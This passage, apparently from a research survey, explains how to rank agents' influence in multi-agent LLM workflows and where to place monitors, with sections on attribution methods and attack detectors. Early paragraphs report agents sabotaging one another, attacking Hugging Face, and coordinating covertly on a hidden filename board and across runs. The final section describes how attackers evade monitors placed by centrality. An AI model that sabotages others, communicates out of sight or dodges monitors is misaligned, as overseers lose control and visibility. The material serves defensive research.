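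How much agents affect each other through shared files depends on the model. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game in a common code repository. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Sonnet 5 agents more often edited files that others had written. All the groups had the same permissions, so their declared graphs would be the same. But an error in one agent's code had more chances to affect the others in the Sonnet 5 groups. Recent edit histories would show this difference.

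Some interactions don't involve messages. In another experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. Some disguised their code as another agent's. A graph of messages would miss this conflict, and an operator who also used system logs might blame the wrong agent.

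In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents in the incident had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how agents built a hidden board out of filenames in a package manager, a tool for distributing software. An operator who logged only messages would have had no record of these links between agents.

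Influence can also cross from one run to another. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, according to Anderson. If an agent read a file written in another run, a time-unrolled graph of the reader's run would leave out the file's author. Recomputing a ranking helps with such channels only after the operator has found and started recording them.

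### The same error in several agents

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake without influencing each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on one version of the game project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a different experiment, agents that shared a limited job queue all tried to get ahead by submitting requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that arise when agents built on similar models share weaknesses.

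Such errors can make logs misleading. If an operator infers influence from who repeated whom, the first agent to use a branch name appears to have influenced the other 17. More data would strengthen this false impression, because the agents would keep making the same choice.

Shared errors also weaken comparisons between agents. If each researcher in the medical workflow is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of runs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of runs, although the graph is the same. Two copies of one model may also give the same wrong answer, which leaves the synthesiser with no conflict to detect.

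Batra and colleagues convert this kind of overlap into a number of independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between three agents' correctness, their votes are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent votes, which is three when ρ = 0 and one when ρ = 1. On questions that had divided the agents at first, twelve rounds of debate reduced three agents to 1.02–1.07 independent voters. In the control condition, where they never communicated, they were worth 1.70–2.10. Not all of that overlap comes from sharing a model, since some questions are hard for any model.

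A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may have the same blind spots. Anderson recommends using a different model, ideally from another model family.

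## Measuring an agent's influence by intervening

To separate influence from the coincidences that shared models produce, an operator can change one agent's output, rerun everything that follows and compare the results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, defines the effect of an event, such as a message, in this way. If U is the score of a run, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

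effect of a message = U(original run) − U(run with the message changed).

The answer depends on what replaces the message.

### Removing, blanking and falsifying

Removing an agent shows how much the system needs it once the other agents have had a chance to do its work. Masking, which blanks the agent's message, removes only the information. Substituting a plausible wrong message shows how much damage an error would do, so it comes closest to measuring criticality. In the medical workflow, the synthesiser may notice that a researcher's report is missing and look up the dose, but copy a wrong dose without checking.

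A blank message can also confuse the receiver, as the long filler did in Bu and colleagues' arithmetic chain. One alternative is a real message from a different task. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tests agents that exchange internal model states instead of text. It compares the real message with no message to test whether receiving anything matters, and with another task's message to test whether the content matters.

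In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) removed and falsified the same agents. Their five agents answered 50 medical questions. The table shows each agent's share of the total loss in score.

| Agent's job | Removed | Mild falsehoods | Strong falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the case facts | 15% | 2% | 33% |
| Set the format and the limits of remote advice | 1% | 1% | 1% |
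| Assess the risk | 5% | 41% | 35% |
| Recommend the next step | 78% | 56% | 32% |
| Pass the answer on unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Strong falsehoods did slightly more damage in the risk assessment than in the recommendation of the next step, although an operator who judged agents by the effect of removing them would watch the recommending agent and largely ignore the one that assesses the risk. Removal can understate an agent's importance when later agents rebuild what is missing. They have less reason to do this when a false message fills the gap. The severity of the error also matters, since mild falsehoods about the case facts did almost no harm.

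### The Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker

Giloni and colleagues' ranker, CAIR for short, replaces messages with different but valid ones. It works as follows:

1. The operator supplies a typical request for each function of the workflow, and the system handles each request normally.
2. For every agent call, a language model writes a replacement output that differs as much as possible from the original but is still a valid response to the same input.
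3. The system reruns the rest of the workflow with the replacement.
4. CAIR measures how far the final output moved and how much the sequence of active agents changed.
5. It combines the two into a score. An agent that was called several times keeps its highest score.
6. When a new request arrives, CAIR finds the most similar typical request and uses its ranking, which requires no further reruns.

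To compare texts, CAIR turns them into vectors and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Let F be the distance between the two final outputs and A the distance between the agent's original output and its replacement. If the run has J calls, and r of them remain when the agent acts (including its own), the score is

0.6 × (F − (r/J) × A) + 0.4 × W,

where W counts the changes to the sequence of agents.

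The subtraction is meant to correct for the size of the replacement, but it also favours late agents. Suppose replacing any agent's output in a chain of four changes both that output and the final one by 0.5. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the first agent and 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 for the last, although both changed the final output equally.

The score also measures how much an answer changes, not how harmful the change is. Rewording a whole answer could raise the score more than changing a dose from 4 mg to 40 mg.

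Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 workflows for tasks such as suggesting gifts or planning trips. A chain of language models generated the workflows, which have 230 functions in total. Ten are chains of five or six agents. In another ten, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In the last ten, a router picks one of three branches to run.

No true ranking exists for these workflows, so the researchers built a reference from ordinary runs without interventions. For each function, they recorded 150 runs, trained a statistical model to predict the final output from what each agent added, and measured how much its predictions depended on each agent's contribution. The table shows how often each method agreed with this reference on the top agent and on the top two in either order.

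| Workflow | Betweenness: top one / top two | Eigenvector: top one / top two | CAIR: top one / top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29% / 42% | 48% / 57% | 35% / 84% |
| Orchestrator | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 66% |
| Router | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 93% / 93% |
| All | 43% / 14% | 49% / 19% | 76% / 81% |

Centrality easily identifies the orchestrator, but it doesn't show which agent comes second because the agents around the orchestrator all have the same position. In the router workflows, centrality also counts branches that never run. Giloni and colleagues show the same problem in a larger system with a research team and a writing team. When a request needed only research, eigenvector centrality still ranked the idle writing team's supervisor tied for first, while CAIR ranked only the agents that ran.

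The reference is itself only a statistical model. Where CAIR disagreed with it, two members of the research team who had not developed CAIR preferred CAIR's ranking in 58% of cases, which is not much better than chance.

The researchers also used CAIR to decide which agents' outputs to check for toxic content. Checking only the top-ranked half of the agents took 28% less time than checking all of them and was about 5% less effective. They didn't try a random half, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

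Analysing a run of J calls takes about J(J + 1)/2 calls, because each replacement requires rerunning the rest of the run. Analysing a run of 13 calls took 24 minutes. The researchers estimate that 15 typical requests with 70 calls each would take about a week, even with only one replacement per call.

### Predicting the final error from local responses

Yu and colleagues' method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the responses along the workflow. This avoids rerunning the whole system for every new question.

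They first run the same question with and without an inserted error. A language model acting as observer compares the two runs at each agent's input and output, and scores the difference from 0 to 1. It does this separately for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. From many such pairs, REPA estimates how upstream differences combine in an agent's input and how much of the input difference reaches its output. With a single type of error, the model for agent i is

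input difference = b<sub>i</sub>z + Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> × (output difference of j)

output difference = m<sub>i</sub> × input difference,

where z is the size of the inserted error and b<sub>i</sub> is the weight with which it enters agent i's input directly. With four types, the weights become matrices, so a factual error in the input can also make the output less relevant.

Suppose, using invented weights, that an error of size 1 enters the synthesiser's input and 0.4 of it reaches the draft. The verifier reads the draft and passes on half of that difference, or 0.2. The output writer's input takes 0.6 of the draft's difference and 0.3 of the verifier's, so it differs by 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The output writer passes on 90% of this, so the final answer differs by 0.27. The method adds up paths as the finite Katz sum did, but uses a separately measured weight for each agent and link.

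Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a mesh, with three Qwen models. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Across conditions that differed in workflow, type of error and where the error entered, REPA's predicted effects had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a model fitted directly from the inserted error to the final output. REPA had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct model.

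These correlations compare conditions, so they don't show how well REPA ranks the agents within one workflow. In a related test that comes closer, the researchers disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent by subtracting from each agent's decline the part that its upstream agents explained. This method found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. When several functions were candidates for repair, restoring the instructions of one agent chosen by this method raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the healthy system's 32%.

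The ErrPropBench-10 benchmark extends the test to 1,500 questions in ten settings, seven of which are subjects such as black holes and the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average prediction error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. An operator should therefore test the predictions on the system's own tasks.

REPA has trouble representing correction. A verifier that warns about an error writes something different from what it would have written in the clean run, and the model counts this as a difference. Because the weights can't be negative, the warning can't lower the predicted effect on the output writer.

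### Why single removals mislead

Suppose both researchers in the medical workflow find the same maximum dose, and the synthesiser needs only one report to get the answer right. Removing both researchers ruins the answer, but removing just one changes nothing, so an operator who tries one removal at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, solve this by considering every group an agent could join. Let v(C) be the system's score when only the agents in group C are present. With n agents in the full set N, agent i's value is

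φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>C⊆N∖{i}</sub> [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of group C come before agent i if the agents join in random order. The second is what i adds to C.

For the two researchers, v is 0 when neither is present and 1 otherwise. Half the time, the first researcher joins an empty group and adds 1. The other half, it joins its colleague and adds 0. Each researcher's value is therefore ½. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) calls this allocation fair because equal agents receive equal credit, agents with no effect receive none, and the shares add up to the total.

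Making one change at a time can also overstate influence. Suppose an answer is wrong only because the synthesiser wrote the wrong dose and the verifier missed it. Correcting either mistake fixes the answer, so each agent appears fully responsible, and the effects add up to two failures when there was only one. Shapley values again give each agent half. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this on an artificial system that failed only when two steps both went wrong. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third step, and their sum was close to the known total of 0.91.

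Two agents can both have a value of ½ and still differ in a way that matters for monitoring. Let v(C) now be the chance of a wrong answer when the agents in C are corrupted. If the answer goes wrong only when both researchers are wrong, each researcher gets ½, even though a single error does no harm. An agent that ruins half of all answers by itself also gets ½.

The main practical problem is the number of runs, because n agents form 2<sup>n</sup> groups, which is 64 for six agents and 1,048,576 for twenty. Adding the agents one by one in random orders gives an estimate with fewer runs, but with 20 agents, 1,000 orders still take about 20,000 runs. Many of the groups also make little sense in a workflow, since without the output writer there is no answer to score.

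Jiang and colleagues instead estimate Shapley values from a single finished run. A language model traces each graded part of the answer back to the messages that support it, and the method calculates the values from which agents each part depends on. On 50 medical questions with three agents working independently, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those from exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for single removals. The method used about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the exact calculation. When the researchers gave every agent an identical copy, the correlation for single removals fell to zero.

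### How many runs a ranking takes

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun shows little. Suppose the system fails 20% of the time normally and 25% of the time when a certain agent is corrupted. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

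runs with the corruption and as many without it. Testing each of 20 agents against the same uncorrupted runs takes 21 × 1,090, or about 23,000 runs. If every agent writes once per run, that is 460,000 model calls, or roughly half as many if each rerun starts at the corrupted agent.

Intervening finds agents whose corruption matters, but ranking them means comparing them with each other. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. With a stricter significance level to allow for that many comparisons, telling 20% from 25% takes about 2,800 runs per agent, or 56,000 in total. Smaller differences require far more runs. Telling 20% from 22% takes about 6,500 runs for each agent, even for a single comparison.

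Intervening on a single agent may often make only a small difference. In Yu and colleagues' six workflows, giving every agent false information lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, but giving it to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

Running the same tasks with and without the corruption prevents one condition from looking better because it happened to get easier tasks. If corruption turns 5% of tasks from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, about 155 tasks are enough to detect the difference. If it turns 10% from right to wrong and chance turns 5% the other way, detecting the difference takes about 470 tasks.

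Graded scores can also reduce the number of measurements needed, because they show partial changes that a right-or-wrong result would miss. Yu and colleagues use 100 measurements per agent. This reduced the uncertainty in their estimates to 19–24% of its level with five measurements, close to the 22% expected if uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

But graded scores add noise if a language model assigns them. Jiang and colleagues had a model grade the same answers three times at its least random setting. Its grades differed between runs on 5% of the criteria for the full team's answer, and on 22% for at least one group of agents.

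Chance can also make an irrelevant agent look influential. Suppose the first agent in a chain has no effect on the outcome and the third makes a fatal choice half the time. If an operator takes a failed run and redraws the first agent's output, the third agent chooses again too, so half of the reruns succeed. Shah's method therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. An operator can also run a control that keeps the agent's original output but reruns everything after it.

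In long runs, it is hard to decide which messages to test. Testing 130 messages with three kinds of replacement and 20 repeats would take 7,800 reruns. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes using the log alone to predict which events have the largest effects, so that developers can focus their reruns on those.

### Tracing blame after a failure

Failure attribution means looking for the agent and step responsible for a failed run. It needs no planned interventions, so an operator might hope to estimate each agent's influence easily from how often it was blamed for past failures.

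In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested language models on this task using their 184 logs of failed runs. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer methods do better on the same benchmark.

In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) built AgentLocate, in which one model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and three others review the proposal and vote. They then trained the first model on the reviews. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the failure and mark where each error begins, spreads or gets corrected. A model then judges which correction would have rescued the run, without rerunning it.

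| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Automatically generated systems | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Xia and colleagues | Automatically generated systems | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | Automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Random choice | Magentic-One | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Xia and colleagues' percentages correspond to only 42 test logs, so their 69.0% has a 95% interval of roughly 54–81%. The difference in how accurately the two new methods identify the agent could easily be due to chance.

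Methods also often identify the right agent but the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in about 60% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 7%.

The labels are uncertain. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this by inserting a known error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. It contains 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). But inserted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined one of the systems in this benchmark and found that models trained on its labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, largely by noticing where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Adding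 more reasoning after that point lowered their accuracy by up to 99 points.

Even perfect attribution would not rank agents by influence, because blame also depends on how often each agent errs. Suppose a planner errs in 10% of runs and 30% of its errors ruin the answer, while an output writer errs in 1% of runs and 95% of its errors ruin the answer. The planner then causes 3 failures per 100 runs and the output writer about 1. The planner gets about three-quarters of the blame, although an error by the output writer is about three times as likely to ruin the answer.

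Blame can also fall on the agent where an error becomes visible. Xia and colleagues found that the agents most often blamed by mistake were those that verify results or search the web. These agents often act late, when earlier mistakes start to show. They were also among the most common true sources of failure, so an operator can't simply discount the blame they receive.

An influential agent may receive no blame for failures. In one of Jiang and colleagues' workflows, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent added almost nothing to the content, but when the researchers gave it disruptive instructions, the system's score dropped sharply. As long as that agent works properly, an operator reading failure logs will see no reason to watch it.

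## Choosing which agents to monitor

Measurements of influence help an operator only if they show where a check would prevent the most harm. Suppose a monitor reads agent i's output in every run. Its average value per run is

value(i) = L × H<sub>i</sub> × d<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>i</sub>.

L is the cost of a wrong final answer. H<sub>i</sub> is the share of runs in which the answer is wrong because of an error in agent i's output, including errors that i only repeated. The monitor catches a share d<sub>i</sub> of these errors in time to correct them. The check costs c<sub>i</sub>. The monitor raises a false alarm with probability f<sub>i</sub>, and each false alarm costs a<sub>i</sub>.

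### Sources and interception points

In the medical workflow, suppose again that the synthesiser keeps 20% of incoming errors and every other agent keeps 90%. Suppose also that each researcher makes an error of its own in 10% of runs, the synthesiser in 3%, the planner and the output writer in 2% each, and the verifier in 1%. These rates are invented too. The table shows the expected number of wrong answers per 1,000 runs, ignoring the rare runs in which two agents err independently.

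| Agent | Chance that its error ruins the answer | Failures from its own errors | Failures a perfect check on its output would prevent | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner P | 0.32 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Researchers R1, R2 (each) | 0.20 | 20 | 23 | 1.5 |
| Synthesiser S | 0.98 | 29 | 75 | 6 |
| Verifier V | 0.90 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Output writer O | 1.00 | 20 | 104 | 0 |

Of the 104 failures, 75 (72%) come from errors that pass through the synthesiser, and 46 of those start with the planner or the researchers. If the synthesiser never made a mistake of its own, 61% of the remaining failures would still pass through it. The verifier's errors ruin the answer 90% of the time, but a perfect check there would prevent only 15 failures, because the verifier seldom errs and the synthesiser's errors can also reach the output writer directly.

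Betweenness counts routes between other agents, so it is better at finding places to intercept errors than at finding the agents whose errors are most harmful. Apart from the output writer, it ranks the agents in the same order as failures prevented: the synthesiser first, then the researchers, then the verifier and the planner. This agreement is partly luck, because betweenness ignores error rates, and the researchers rank second in failures prevented mainly because they err so often. Betweenness is a poor guide to how harmful each error is, since it ranks the researchers above the verifier, whose errors each do more harm.

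Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a check costs $0.50, and false alarms occur in 5% of runs and cost $10 each. If a monitor catches 60% of errors wherever it is placed, monitoring the synthesiser saves a net of about $3.50 per run and monitoring a researcher saves $0.35. Monitoring the verifier loses $0.09 per run and monitoring the planner loses $0.61, so the operator would do better to leave those two unmonitored.

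Estimating how often an agent keeps incoming errors takes many runs, but this choice doesn't require a precise estimate. If the synthesiser dropped every incoming error, its own errors would still account for half of all failures. If it kept 90% of them, nearly 90% of failures would pass through it. In both cases, it is the best agent to monitor among those that run before the output writer.

### Checking only the last agent

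Every error that ruins the answer passes through the output writer, so a perfect monitor there would prevent all 104 failures. If costs are equal, the output writer is the better place to monitor when the detection rate there is more than 72% of the rate at the synthesiser. For example, if a monitor at the synthesiser catches 60% of errors, one at the output writer has to catch more than about 43%.

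That may be difficult if the final answer contains only a dose, without the reports behind it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRA-Audit* that giving the last monitor the whole history also has drawbacks. The source of an error is hard to find in a long history, and by then more of the work may need redoing. Catching an error at the synthesiser means rerunning at most four agents, while catching it at the output writer may mean rerunning all six. The correction may also come too late, for example after a refund has gone out.

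Even so, the last agent is often a good place for the first monitor. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) inserted faults into more than 100 generated workflows and recorded over 15,000 runs. They changed an agent's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, in proportions taken from Cemri and colleagues' failure data. Faults at the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults at the first. Faults in the middle did less because later agents often corrected the errors.

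Among the middle agents, damage rose strongly with the number of incoming links and hardly at all with the number of outgoing links. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who rank agents with many incoming links as safer receivers. However, Li and colleagues corrupt one message sent to an agent, while Ro and colleagues disrupt the agent itself.

Ro and colleagues turn their findings into a simple rule: check the last agent, then the first, then the middle agents in order of their number of incoming links. With the same number of checks, this gave higher accuracy than placing them at random or at even intervals. In the medical workflow, the rule would put two monitors at the output writer and the planner. If each catches 60% of errors independently, they prevent 64 failures per 1,000 runs, compared with 80 for monitors at the output writer and the synthesiser. The rule's choice prevents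 fewer failures because this planner rarely errs, so an operator should change the order if measurements of the system support a different one.

The type of check also matters. Ro and colleagues tested several, including asking a model to revise its own answer, comparing repeated answers, and holding a debate. A single check could take up to 28.9 times as long as the original call and cost up to 53.2 times as much. The most expensive check wasn't always the most accurate, and some checks lowered accuracy. Their system therefore predicts which check has the highest value of

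accuracy gain − λ × cost,

where λ is how much accuracy the operator would give up to save one unit of cost.

The system lets later agents continue while a check runs, and redoes their work if the check changes the message substantially. This shortened the time to a fully checked answer by up to 48.7%, but it is safe only if the later agents can't do anything irreversible before the check finishes.

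### Choosing several monitors together

The two agents with the highest individual scores aren't always the best pair to monitor. Suppose the operator can't usefully check the output writer and has two perfect monitors for the other agents. The synthesiser (75) and a researcher (23) have the two highest scores in the table. Monitoring both prevents only 75 failures, because every harmful error from the researcher also passes through the synthesiser. Monitoring the synthesiser and the verifier prevents 84, because the verifier's own errors start after the synthesiser's monitor.

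Overlap matters less when monitors are unreliable, because a second check can catch what the first missed. If each monitor independently catches 60% of errors, the second pair's advantage shrinks from 9 failures per 1,000 runs to about 1.5.

Adding up individual scores ignores overlap between the chosen nodes. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) does this when it compares centrality measures for placing monitors in physical control systems, picking the set with the highest total centrality. Ghorbani and colleagues instead discount overlap when they choose people to correct a rumour. Someone whom one chosen person already reaches counts a quarter as much as someone new, and someone whom two already reach counts an eighth as much.

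The greedy method first picks the best single monitor, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the set most, recalculating the gains each time. In the example, it picks the synthesiser and then the verifier. With six agents, an operator could instead compare all 15 pairs, but choosing 26 of 130 model calls in a long run allows far too many combinations to try.

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, under certain conditions. Let F(A) be the harm that a set of monitors A prevents, with F = 0 for no monitors. Adding a monitor must never reduce F, and returns must diminish. That is, if set A is part of a larger set B, and monitor i is in neither, then

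F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B).

The guarantee follows from how quickly greedy selection closes the gap in value between its set and the best set of k monitors. Adding all k of the best monitors would close the gap, so, because returns diminish, adding at least one of them alone must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so at most 1 − 1/k of the gap remains. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

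Agent systems can violate both conditions. An extra monitor can do more harm than good through false alarms. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell when every link had a detector. Returns can also increase when an error has several routes. Suppose the planner makes an error and every agent keeps 90% of incoming errors. The error reaches the synthesiser's draft with probability 0.96. A perfect check on one researcher reduces this only to 0.81, because the error can still arrive through the other researcher. Adding a check on the second researcher reduces it to zero, a drop about five times as large as the first. A greedy method may pick neither check, because it evaluates one addition at a time.

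Diminishing returns can reappear if the synthesiser compares the reports. In an earlier example, it keeps an error with probability 0.9 when both researchers repeat it but 0.2 when only one does. Checking one researcher then reduces the probability of a wrong draft from 0.77 to 0.18, and checking the other as well removes only the remaining 0.18. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on how the agents respond as well as on the graph.

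BRA-Audit applies greedy selection to a time-unrolled graph. Before each round, it gives every message a weight:

rounds since the last check on its author × (1 + number of later messages that depend on it).

It then chooses the check that removes the most unchecked weight from everything downstream, and recalculates before choosing the next. A message counts as unchecked if any route from it avoids the monitors, so here too, two checks may be useful only in combination. The weights don't include measured error rates or keeping rates.

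Wang, Lin and colleagues tested BRA-Audit on AgentsNet, a set of coordination problems such as electing a leader. An attack reduced the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.82 using 54,500 tokens per task. PeerGuard, which checks agents in every round, reached 0.84 using 65,800 tokens, and a debate among the agents reached 0.87 using 76,100. These defences also differ in how they check messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing where to check.

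An operator could also save money by checking the synthesiser only when the researchers disagree. But Kurni (2026) warns in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agreement can hide an error. This policy would miss the planner's errors whenever both researchers repeat them.

### Defences that read the messages

A fixed ranking gives the same agents to monitor in every run, no matter which agent goes wrong. Some defences use both the communication graph and the messages to find suspicious agents during a run.

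*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network, which represents each node by combining its own data with its neighbours'. After each round, the system converts the agents' messages into vectors and feeds them to the network along with the links between agents. The network, trained on runs with labelled attackers, estimates the probability that each agent has been attacked. The system then cuts all outgoing links from the agents it flags.

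In a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, 25% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers at the start of an attack. After three more rounds, the figure was 74% without the G-Safeguard defence and 29% with it. G-Safeguard stopped most of the spread but didn't repair the agents that were already wrong, a limit that its developers acknowledge. But when attacks came through tools, Claude 3.5 Haiku agents did worse with the defence than without it in all four types of graph. In the star, for example, the figures were 25% with it and 17% without.

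A detector trained on eight agents also worked in larger systems without retraining. With 80 agents, it reduced the share of wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 23% to 2%. With 65 agents, it reduced that share from 51% to 12%. A ranking of agents, by contrast, has to be recalculated for every new graph.

Labelled attacks are hard to collect, and new attacks may look different from known ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its detector only on normal runs. It represents each agent as a vector based on the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average of all agents' messages. To imitate attacks, it adds noise to some of these vectors and trains the detector to separate them from the normal ones. In use, the system flags the agents that differ most from the rest and cuts their outgoing links.

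The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini agents that gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds. The familiar attack put malicious instructions in an agent's prompt, and G-Safeguard had trained on attacks of this kind. The new attack put false records in an agent's memory, but both detectors had trained on data from the prompt attack.

| Graph | Familiar attack: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | New attack: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
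|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42 | 19 | 24 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| Tree | 33 | 19 | 24 | 21 | 17 | 8 |
| Star | 50 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 11 | 7 |
| Random | 42 | 19 | 30 | 24 | 13 | 13 |

G-Safeguard did better against the attack it was trained on, while BlindGuard did as well or better against the new one. But every test had exactly three malicious agents, and BlindGuard always flagged three. A version that instead flags every agent above a fixed score doesn't depend on that number, and it did about as well in some cases but worse in others. In the star network, under the attack G-Safeguard was trained on, 27% of agents were wrong with the fixed-score version, compared with 22% with the version that flags three.

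In one run on a star network, BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which wasn't malicious but had received misleading content from an outer agent. Cutting the centre's outgoing links kept that content from reaching the others, so the centre was still a good place to intercept it. The mistake did little harm because every agent had the question and could answer without the centre. In Li and colleagues' refund system, however, cutting off a central supervisor could stop the whole task. BlindGuard's accuracy in attack-free runs stayed within two points of the undefended system, but those runs used the same kind of question.

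Both detectors look for unusual messages, which aren't necessarily harmful. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard could flag an honest agent for reasoning in an unusual style and miss a malicious one that stayed on topic and included plausible caveats. Ordinary mistakes may be even harder to detect, since a report with a dose of 40 mg reads almost the same as one with 4 mg, and no agent stands out if they all make the same mistake.

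Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, start from the final decision instead. A separate language model gives every message a score g<sub>ij</sub> of 1 if it supports the receiver's next output, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it has little effect. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if it agrees with the group's final answer and −1 if it doesn't. Earlier scores follow by working backwards:

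score(i) = (1/k<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> g<sub>ij</sub> × score(j),

where k<sub>i</sub> is the number of agents that receive i's message. The researchers compare this to PageRank, but here the links have measured signs.

Suppose four agents read an attacker's message. Three reject it and end with the group's answer, and one accepts it and ends with a different answer. Each of the four contributes −1, so the attacker scores −1. If the attack succeeds, the attacker scores close to 1, and its disagreement with the honest agents lowers their scores. The method averages each agent's scores over the rounds, flags agents that are on average at least 1.5 points from the others, and cuts off their messages. An honest agent that persuades a sceptical group could look much like a successful attacker.

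When five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions in open discussion, an attack reduced their accuracy from 89% to 76%. Node evaluation restored it to 86% and G-Safeguard to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider when the graph and the attacked agents changed during the test. Average accuracy over five attacks and an attack-free condition was then 88% with node evaluation and 83% with G-Safeguard. Node evaluation identified the attacker 92% of the time, and G-Safeguard did so 84% of the time.

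Working backwards from the decision seems to improve detection. When Wu and colleagues instead used only the scores that agents received from their immediate readers, detection on fixed graphs fell from 92% to 86% in open discussion and from 93% to 85% in a hierarchy. When the full method picked the wrong agent, it tended to pick one that the attack had badly affected, so cutting that agent off could still limit the damage.

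All three methods check every agent's messages, so none saves checks by skipping most agents. BlindGuard does this with little computation by comparing vectors, which increased the time for three rounds from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes. Node evaluation needs a language model to score every message. An operator could run a detector that needs little computation on all agents and reserve more demanding checks for the messages it flags and for agents with a high H<sub>i</sub>.

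### Attackers who know the ranking

H<sub>i</sub> is based on the assumption that errors occur at fixed rates. But an attacker who knows where the monitors are can target an unmonitored agent instead, and Li and colleagues found that an informed attacker defeated their fixed ranking. Monitors placed by centrality are easy to avoid if the attacker knows the graph, because the attacker can calculate the same scores.

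Suppose an attacker can corrupt any one agent in the medical workflow except the output writer, and the operator has one perfect monitor. If the monitor always checks the synthesiser, the attacker can corrupt the verifier and succeed 90% of the time. The attacker succeeds just as often against a monitor that always checks the verifier, by corrupting the synthesiser, whose draft goes directly to the output writer. If the operator chooses between the two at random before each run, either attack succeeds 45% of the time.

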